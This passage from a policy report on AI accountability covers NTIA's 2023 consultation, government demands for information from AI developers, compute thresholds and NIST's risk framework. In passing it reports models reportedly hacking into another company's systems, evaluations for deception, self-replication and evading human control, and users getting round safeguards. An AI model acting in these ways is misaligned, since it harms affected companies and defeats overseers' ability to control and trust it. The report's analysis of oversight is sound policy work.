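Goodman acknowledges the comments on intellectual property but largely leaves the subject aside because other agencies were already studying it. The Copyright Office had opened its own inquiry in August 2023, and the Patent and Trademark Office was working on related questions. This division of labour was reasonable, since the Copyright Office had the expertise and NTIA might have confused matters by issuing its own conclusions. Still, an illustrator who submitted a comment in May 2023 would have found that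 NTIA acknowledged her concern without making a recommendation about it, and she would have had to write again to another agency.

An agency can reduce this problem by saying at the start which subjects it will refer elsewhere, and by forwarding the comments on those subjects. The volume of comments on a subject shows how much it troubles the people who wrote, but does not give the agency authority to act on it.

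### What a public docket cannot contain

NTIA told commenters not to include confidential material, such as proprietary information or sensitive personal details, because it would generally post all comments online without changes. Public comments let a startup read what a large competitor asked for, and let a journalist check whether a company is making the same promises to the government as to its customers.

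Publishing comments limits what the government can learn from them. Suppose that in May 2023 a developer had an unreleased model that performed worryingly well in a test of hacking skills. The developer would have had little reason to describe the result where competitors, customers and potential attackers could read it, and the government had instructed commenters not to include proprietary information. The developer could still write a sincere and useful comment about how governments should test models without mentioning the model that had prompted its views.

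Some companies apparently wanted a more private channel. Anthropic suggested that developers share information about large training runs confidentially with regulators, but NTIA's docket could not take that kind of information. Individuals had a similar problem. A rejected job applicant who wanted to show that a hiring tool had treated her unfairly might have had to publish her employment history or a medical condition.

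Commenters also chose what to leave out, and NTIA had no power to demand the information they omitted. The docket was therefore a good source on what companies wanted from government, but it offered limited evidence of what their systems could do.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA's report ends with eight recommendations under three headings, which NTIA (2024) also summarised in a fact sheet:

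| Heading | Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Audits and auditors | Guidelines on how to design an audit and certify auditors |
| Guidance | Disclosure and access | Standard disclosures, possibly in the style of nutrition labels |
| Guidance | Liability | Advice on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm |
| Support | People and tools | Money for test data, computing power and expert staff |
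| Support | Research | Better evaluation methods, and ways to trace AI-generated content |
| Requirements | Independent evaluations | Compulsory evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems, as needed |
| Requirements | Capacity across government | National registers of high-risk uses, incidents and audits |
| Requirements | Contracting | Sound AI practices as a condition of federal contracts and grants |

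Goodman says policymakers can consider these separately, though some depend on others in practice. If agencies required audits before anyone had agreed on what an audit should cover, companies could comply by doing very little. She accepts that it may not yet be feasible to audit every high-risk system, and suggests that some requirements start later.

The recommendations needed different amounts of political support. Agencies could write guidelines and improve disclosures under their existing powers, although legislation might speed up the disclosure work. Congress would have to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. The government had so far launched it only as a pilot. Some agencies already had the authority to require evaluations, but others would need a new law.

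The Center for Data Innovation criticised both NTIA's request for comment and the report that followed. When the request came out, the Center's *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023) argued that many proposals to regulate AI wrongly assumed that it was fundamentally dangerous and that consumers needed the government to protect them. Omaar's response to the report, *NTIA’s AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, was milder and called it "a mixed bag". She thought guidance and support would improve accountability, but objected that regulation would make businesses spend money on auditors and lawyers instead of AI developers and engineers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt more quickly.

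ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) repeats the objections and omits the praise, which makes the disagreement look wider than it was. Omaar welcomed the two headings that contain five of the eight recommendations. Her point about cost is fair, because preparing for an audit takes engineers' time away from the product. Her short statement gives no evidence for her claim that voluntary frameworks are more effective. Such frameworks do adapt quickly, but a company can also quickly abandon one that becomes inconvenient.

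### After the change of administration

NTIA could only advise, so the next administration had nothing to repeal, but it did remove much of the basis for the recommendations. Goodman had described the work as a natural follow-on to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump signed another order calling for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

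The recommendations on research and on people and tools survived best. The plan backed both work on the science of evaluating AI and continued support for the National AI Research Resource. Goodman had called the AI Safety Institute an important step for research. The Commerce Department kept it, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its emphasis to voluntary agreements with companies and risks to national security.

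The guidance on audits and disclosure lost part of its legal basis because Goodman had relied on tasks that the revoked order gave to NIST. Under the Action Plan, NIST was to produce guidelines on evaluation, but mainly to help federal agencies assess the AI they use, which is a smaller job than defining an audit for the whole economy. Goodman had expected liability standards to emerge largely from court cases, so they depended less on who was president.

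In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's instructions on contracting. The new instructions still required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. The government could therefore still influence AI companies through its purchasing, although the new administration put more weight on buying AI quickly.

The Action Plan did the least on the two recommendations that would have placed the most new demands on private companies. It contained no general requirement for independent evaluations of high-risk systems and no national register of them. NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, said in its request for ideas for the plan that one aim was to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation.

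### Four other consultations

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its own request for comment on AI on 26 May 2023, while NTIA's was still open. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained 29 questions, on subjects including greenhouse gas emissions, job losses, national security and how AI might help people take part in politics. The deadline for responses was 7 July.

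OSTP limited each response to ten pages, excluding the cover and references, and allowed one response per person or organisation. These limits made the comments quicker to read and prevented companies with large policy departments from submitting far more material than everyone else, but they left little room for detailed evidence across 29 questions. Like NTIA, OSTP asked people not to send proprietary information. It offered to take account of comments people had already sent to NTIA, so they did not have to repeat them.

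OSTP wanted the answers for a National AI Strategy. President Biden's executive order came less than four months after the deadline and covered many of the same subjects, but the timing alone does not show that the comments changed it.

The effects of a consultation are easier to judge when the government publishes its proposals first, as Britain did. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their industries, and proposed a central function to coordinate the regulators. According to the law firm Freshfields, the government rejected a wide-ranging law like the EU's AI Act. Ministers then consulted for 12 weeks. They received 409 written responses and engaged with another 364 people through meetings and workshops, according to RPC's *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation*.

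The UK government's 2024 response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, kept both the principles and the central function. The government said it had started to set up the central function, announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells found very little change from the original proposals and described the response as mainly self-congratulatory.

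The UK government went further than its basic framework on the most capable general-purpose AI systems, making a case for binding requirements on the few organisations developing them. It would legislate only once it was confident that it understood the risks. The consultation may have encouraged this change, but ministers said they had also drawn on the international AI safety summit they hosted in November 2023.

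Australia also sought public comment in 2023, on the discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The Australian Government received over 500 submissions, more than 20% of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. In January 2024 it published an interim response, which the law firm Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* summarises. The government concluded that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI and that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or take another approach, and planned to consult again. OECD's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2025) observes that the government did not immediately move to legislate.

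The American request of 2025 drew by far the largest response:

| Consultation | Written responses | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA, April to June 2023 | Over 1,440 | Published eight recommendations |
| UK white paper, March to June 2023 | 409 | Kept its framework and made a case for later binding rules |
| Australia, 2023 | Over 500 | Said it would seek to regulate, in a form still to be decided |
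| US AI Action Plan, February to March 2025 | 10,068 | Published the plan in July 2025 |

NITRD published the 2025 request on 6 February and accepted comments until 15 March. Its purpose was narrower than NTIA's. NTIA had asked what role government policy should have, if any, whereas the new administration had already decided that the plan would strengthen "America's AI dominance" and avoid excessive burdens on companies. Commenters could still influence the choice of measures. The White House (2025) said in April that the huge number of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. That is probably true, but their number does not measure agreement with the administration. NITRD tried to remove proprietary information before posting the responses, so outsiders could not use this docket to learn about unreleased systems either.

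Reading so many comments takes a long time. At ten minutes each, NTIA's 1,440 would take one person about six working weeks, and the 10,068 responses in 2025 would take 42. The White House published its plan about 18 weeks after the comment deadline. IFP, a think tank, built a searchable database of the recommendations in the 2025 responses because it considered the usual manual methods too slow. Such software can find every comment that mentions a given topic, such as export controls. It is less reliable at finding unusual comments that fit no category, which may be the ones an agency most needs to read.

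## Getting information from developers

In 2023, developers had little reason to disclose worrying test results in public filings. Governments that wanted this information had to ask companies directly and decide how much legal force to use. Their main attempts that year ranged from voluntary requests to orders under a Cold War statute.

| Who asked | Whom | Legal power | Risk in refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
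| White House, July 2023 | Seven AI companies | None | Bad publicity |
| UK government, autumn 2023 | Leading developers | None | Bad publicity before a summit |
| Italy's data protection authority, March 2023 | OpenAI | EU privacy law | Fines and a ban on using Italians' data |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), July 2023 | OpenAI | Consumer protection law | A court order to comply |
| US Commerce Department, from October 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Defense Production Act | Prosecution |

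### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. Most of the commitments concerned conduct, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights. (Weights are a trained model's parameter values, so anyone who copies them has the model.) In the two that dealt with information, the companies agreed to tell each other and governments what they learned about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its abilities, limits and suitable uses.

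The White House had no power to demand these promises, and the companies negotiated the terms. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then on the market, so they did not require a new report on GPT-4. The companies also set no deadlines and did not agree on a common format.

Companies' public disclosures about their voluntary commitments to the White House were uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score on the promise to protect model weights was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security that they did not disclose, but a government relying on public reports could not have distinguished them from companies with poor security.

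A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that promised outside testing and then skipped it might face the same charge, but the FTC would first have to learn of the omission.

### Britain asks for safety policies

In the weeks before the AI safety summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It also issued a list of nine practices that readers could compare with the companies' policies, including testing for dangerous capabilities, securing model weights and letting outsiders report flaws. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies a few days before the summit opened.

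The most useful part was the common list of nine headings, which let readers compare companies' answers and see, for example, whether a company had written two pages on securing model weights or only a sentence. The summit also provided a deadline that ministers had no power to impose, because no company attending would want to be the only one that had sent nothing.

However, a policy describes what a company intends to do. Ministers had not asked for results, and a developer could publish a detailed procedure for testing whether its models help people make weapons without disclosing whether it had run the tests or what it had found.

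### Italy's order to OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports of the bug led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to open an inquiry on its own initiative, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order without waiting for the full board to meet, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records.

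The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the restriction took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. OpenAI then had 20 days to describe what it had done to comply and to supply anything that might justify its conduct. According to La Voce di New York (2023), the main objections were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it to train its models.

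OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate. In April the Garante announced in *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy) that it would suspend the restriction if the company met a list of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after publishing a fuller account of how it used personal data and adding a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. A written request alone might never have produced these changes. The regulator obtained them in four weeks, probably because every day of delay kept OpenAI out of a large market.

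The punishment took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the grounds were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court found that Italy had no right to judge the company; PPC Land stresses that it did not find OpenAI innocent. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead, and OpenAI had set up in Ireland while the Italian inquiry was still running.

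Italy's experience supports quick, temporary orders better than long investigations by a single country, because a company can move its legal base during a 19-month inquiry but can't easily do so in 20 days.

### The FTC's questions

In July 2023 The Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted civil investigative demand (the FTC's version of a subpoena) addressed to OpenAI. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* notes that outsiders seldom learn of an FTC consumer investigation until the agency closes it or brings a case.

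The FTC's power came from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it harms consumers in a way they can't avoid and the benefits do not outweigh the harm. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data, and whether false statements by its models had damaged people's reputations. Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counted 49 questions and 17 classes of documents. Among other things, investigators asked for:

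- the sources of the training data, and how OpenAI had vetted them
- how it assessed the safety of a product before launch
- complaints about false or disparaging statements, and what it did with them
- how many users the March 2023 bug had affected, and what data it had exposed
- attempts by users to trick the models into ignoring their instructions.

The demand covered the period since 1 June 2020, according to Gizmodo. Thurrott's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and the Impact of its AI Hallucinations* reports that OpenAI also had to suspend its routine destruction of documents. Without that instruction, a company that deletes old messages every 90 days might lose the best evidence of what its staff knew before a launch. CPO Magazine reports that investigators also asked about any internal decision to delay or restrict a model for safety reasons.

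Senator Ted Cruz objected to the FTC's demand in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He argued that Congress had not authorised the agency to pursue harms such as "disinformation", and that handing over details of users who got round ChatGPT's filters would amount to surveillance. His concern about users was reasonable, since a demand for a company's records can also expose its customers. His argument about authority is weaker when applied to the rest of the demand, because the FTC has brought cases over poor data security for many years.

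OpenAI's answers may have told the FTC a great deal, but they have not become public, so researchers, customers and other regulators learned mainly what the FTC had asked.

The FTC used the same power again in October 2026, when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The circumstances were more alarming than in 2023, because OpenAI had confirmed that summer that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then confirmed three similar incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the agency's confirmation and said the probe began that summer.

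*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Testimony lets an investigator ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, which is hard to do with documents. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

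State governments can also demand information from developers. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, seeking records on topics including advertising and how the company keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

All of these demands follow some suspicion of harm. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to write a special report even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law, which is useful when a regulator does not yet know enough to suspect anything in particular. In September 2025, the FTC used this power on seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, asking them, among other things, how they monitored for negative effects before and after release.

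### Questions a developer cannot answer

According to CPO Magazine, one of the questions the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023 was what prompts its model to make a disparaging statement about someone. OpenAI could answer part of this from its files by handing over users' complaints, the conversations behind them, its own test results and a description of the filters it had added. But it could not explain how the network had produced a particular false sentence, even under threat of a penalty.

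In April 2023 OpenAI admitted a similar limit to the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator. The GDPR gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, but a language model has no entry for each person that an employee could amend. OpenAI said that correcting such errors was technically impossible for the time being, and offered ways to have the information erased instead. A company can block answers about a person without understanding why the model got facts about them wrong.

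For many legal purposes, regulators can rely on a developer's records without a theory of how its model works. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot as a reliable source on public figures, but its own test shows false claims in 12 of every 100 answers about them. To prove deception, the FTC needs the advertisement, the test result and evidence of who had seen that result. ArentFox Schiff similarly expected the FTC to look for answers that conflicted with OpenAI's public statements.

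Records are less useful for deciding what should happen next. If the developer says it has fixed the problem by training the model on corrected examples, the regulator can request the new test results and may learn that the rate has fallen from 12 to 3. The results will not show whether the rate would stay at 3 for people who were not in the test.

An honest "we don't know" is also useful when a company is legally required to answer. If a developer has to state in writing that it never tested its chatbot on questions about private individuals, investigators learn where the danger might be, and the company will find it harder to claim later that it took every reasonable precaution. Such a demand obtains only the information the company already has, so getting new evidence requires a duty to run tests, or access that lets someone else run them.

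### Executive Order 14110

The demands on OpenAI came after something had gone wrong. In October 2023, President Biden tried to get AI developers to report information routinely, before any harm occurred. Section 4.2 of his *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

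The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities. This is sensible because users often find ways round safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them.

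The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, on three subjects:

- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them.
- **Red-teaming.** They had to supply the results of red-team tests and describe any measures taken in response.

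NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Section 4.2 required companies to report tests but did not itself require them to run any, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could truthfully report that it had no results.

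Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The cluster reports gave the government a way to check the developers' reports. If a cluster had run at capacity for months and no developer had reported a large model, officials could question the cluster's owner. Under a different law, the order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models.

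The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports from developers. Developers submitted these reports to the government in confidence, so the public could not judge their quality.

### Did Biden stretch the Defense Production Act?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that President Truman could direct industry during the Korean War. Presidents have mainly used it to prioritise defence contracts and pay for extra production. Section 4.2 relied on the Act's power to gather information, which lets a president require reports and inspect records as needed to administer the Act, or to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

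Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act by requiring AI developers to report to the government. She concedes that the Act's wording is broad, but reads the power to collect information as tied to its main purpose of ensuring that goods vital to defence are available, and AI was in no danger of running short. In her view, the government wanted the reports to prepare for future regulation, and courts might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so.

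Her reading of the Act is strict. She also faults President Trump for using it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and President Biden for using it in the baby formula shortage. A court that adopted her reading would therefore have had to disapprove of much recent practice.

Mehra's evidence about the order's purpose is weaker than her reading of the statute. To show that the reporting rules addressed "generic societal harms", she quotes passages on ethical development, labelling AI-generated content, and discrimination. These all come from the opening sections, which set out the aims of the whole order. The tests listed in the reporting rules themselves, in section 4.2, concern weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-replication. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, "whether physical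 or cyber-based", and a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is clearly relevant to that.

The strongest part of Mehra's objection still holds after this correction. A test showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid measures how dangerous a product is, whereas the Act concerns industry's capacity to support defence. A judge could reasonably have ruled either way. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, so much of section 4.2 might have withstood a legal challenge with a different preamble. No court had decided the question when the order ended.

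### Working out the compute threshold

The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which developers in 2023 often couldn't predict before training. The order therefore set a temporary compute threshold, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

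An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For a language model, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

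| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Biden's order would not have required a report on the model with 500 billion parameters. The EU's AI Act would cover the model because its threshold is lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations used in training.

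One advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, because computing time is expensive and must be budgeted. Another is that an inspector can check the figure without understanding the model. If a company runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days, it performs about 6 × 10^25 operations, so a claim to have stayed below 10^26 is believable. The same run with 40,000 chips would total about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would contradict that claim.

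Computation is a poor measure of a model's danger, and it gets worse with time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 6 × 10^24 after two, which is below even the EU's threshold.

This has already happened to some extent. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek still reported performance comparable to that of leading models whose developers keep the weights private.

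An American developer that trained a model with the same amount of computation would not have had to report it under Biden's order, which was then still in force. The Commerce Secretary could have lowered the threshold, since the order provided for regular updates. But each reduction covers more developers of ordinary models, and a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain the same coverage. A threshold works better for deciding which developers to ask for information than for deciding which models are dangerous.

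### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. Every quarter, companies would tell the bureau about training runs above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

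For over a year the federal government relied mainly on agreements with developers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

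On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It puts the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, in charge of a classified process for testing how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for a decision on a model they are still building, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a licence.

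| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and tests | Access to the model |
| When it first learns of a model | Before or during training | Up to 30 days before release to partners, or earlier if the developer asks |
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations, until revised | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |

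Trump's scheme is better in one important respect, because access to the model lets officials run tests that the developer never thought of or never wanted to run. A duty to report can only bring in results that already exist. Selecting models by ability also avoids the trouble with counting operations. But officials may not learn about a model that a company uses only internally, and a month is a short time to examine a complicated one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

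Outsiders also have difficulty judging the framework because the administration has kept it secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public did not know which models it included, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Hiding the test questions makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the list of partners or the procedure for joining. An official later told reporters that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still unpublished in mid-October.

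The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. In June 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. After seeing this, other developers may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA. Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The administration presents its approach as cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. If companies take part mainly because they fear what else the government might do, the scheme may gather plenty of information,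 but the companies will have less protection than a published law would give them.

### Duties that do not wait for a question

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require developers to report information even if no one asks for it, and a president can't revoke these laws by executive order.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess such risks from models used internally, which the federal scheme could easily miss. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people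 are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who reveal serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Compute thresholds also limit what developers must report. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, which California defines by the same 10^26 threshold, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Under this provision, a company doesn't have to publish reports on models below the threshold, however capable they are, though it must still publish its framework if it has trained even one larger model. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, mostly covering events that cause death or injury. If a model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

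New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. They too must publish safety frameworks if their revenue exceeds $500 million, but they will have only 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined $1 million for a first violation. Officials will hear of incidents sooner under the shorter deadline, but the first report may say little more than that something has happened. According to Curi, a federal task force also announced in October 2026 that the whole industry must report incidents immediately.

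The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure from developers. Since 2 August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation must include the number of parameters and the computation used in training, both of which OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 in 2023. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, and report serious incidents.

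The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.

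## Assessing risk

Risk assessment is the procedure for preparing to decide whether to use a system, change it or abandon it. Someone still has to make that decision after receiving the developer's documents and test results.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was the main American guide to assessing AI risk. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. For example, a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting 1,000 job applicants and the certainty of wrongly rejecting 10 both come to 10 expected wrongful rejections. But NIST lets organisations give severity extra weight, and a shop chain might consider the first risk worse because 1,000 wrongful rejections at once could lead to a large lawsuit.

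### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It splits these into 72 desired outcomes, and organisations may choose the ones that suit their needs and resources.

To govern the risk, the chain decides who is responsible for the tool before anyone uses it. NIST wants senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk and organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems. The chain also needs a plan for retiring the tool and a fallback in case the vendor's software fails during a hiring season.

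Mapping means describing the tool's purpose, its setting and the people its mistakes could hurt. Staff record gaps in the information the tool is based on, such as training data that included few applicants over 60. They estimate the likelihood and size of each effect from past uses of similar tools, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. The chain should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Stopping at this point costs little, because the chain has not yet paid for tests or rebuilt its hiring around the scores.

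If it goes ahead, the chain measures the most serious risks first. It might compare women's and men's pass rates, or ask experienced recruiters to reread a sample of rejected applications. NIST wants tests to resemble actual use, and asks organisations to write down any risks they will not or cannot measure. Without such a list, a report can show ten good scores and omit an eleventh risk that was too difficult to test. Human recruiters make mistakes too, so the chain also needs their results as a baseline. NIST warns that this comparison is hard because people and software do the same job differently.

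Finally, the chain manages each risk by reducing it, passing it on (through insurance, for example), avoiding it or accepting it. NIST also suggests considering methods that don't use AI. The chain records any remaining risk, keeps monitoring the tool, hears appeals from applicants and makes sure someone can turn the tool off. If the appeals show after six months that the tool misreads foreign qualifications, staff should add that risk to the map and measure it. NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

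### A framework without a pass mark

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to accept to achieve its aims. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 1 in 50 qualified applicants. The framework allows an employer that tolerates 1 in 20 to buy the tool and one that tolerates only 1 in 200 to turn it down.

One of the framework's 72 outcomes calls for showing that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself. A vendor that advertises its use of the framework is describing its procedure, so a customer who wants to know whether the tool is safe enough still has to ask how much risk the vendor decided to tolerate.

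NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using an AI system if severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and to resume only when they can manage the risks. This is the closest NIST comes to setting its own limit on risk, but it gives no numerical thresholds for these conditions and nobody enforces the advice.

NIST has good reason not to set a single limit, because none would suit every industry. An error rate of 1 in 20 might be fine for film recommendations but intolerable for drug doses. NIST tells organisations to use the limits in existing laws and professional standards, and to set a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist. It also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out what they should tolerate, as was the case with general-purpose chatbots in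 2023.

NIST is now revising the framework. It reports that under the AI Action Plan of July 2025 it must remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This will presumably affect the outcomes on workforce diversity, but it need not affect the separate outcome on measuring bias, which matters more for a hiring tool.

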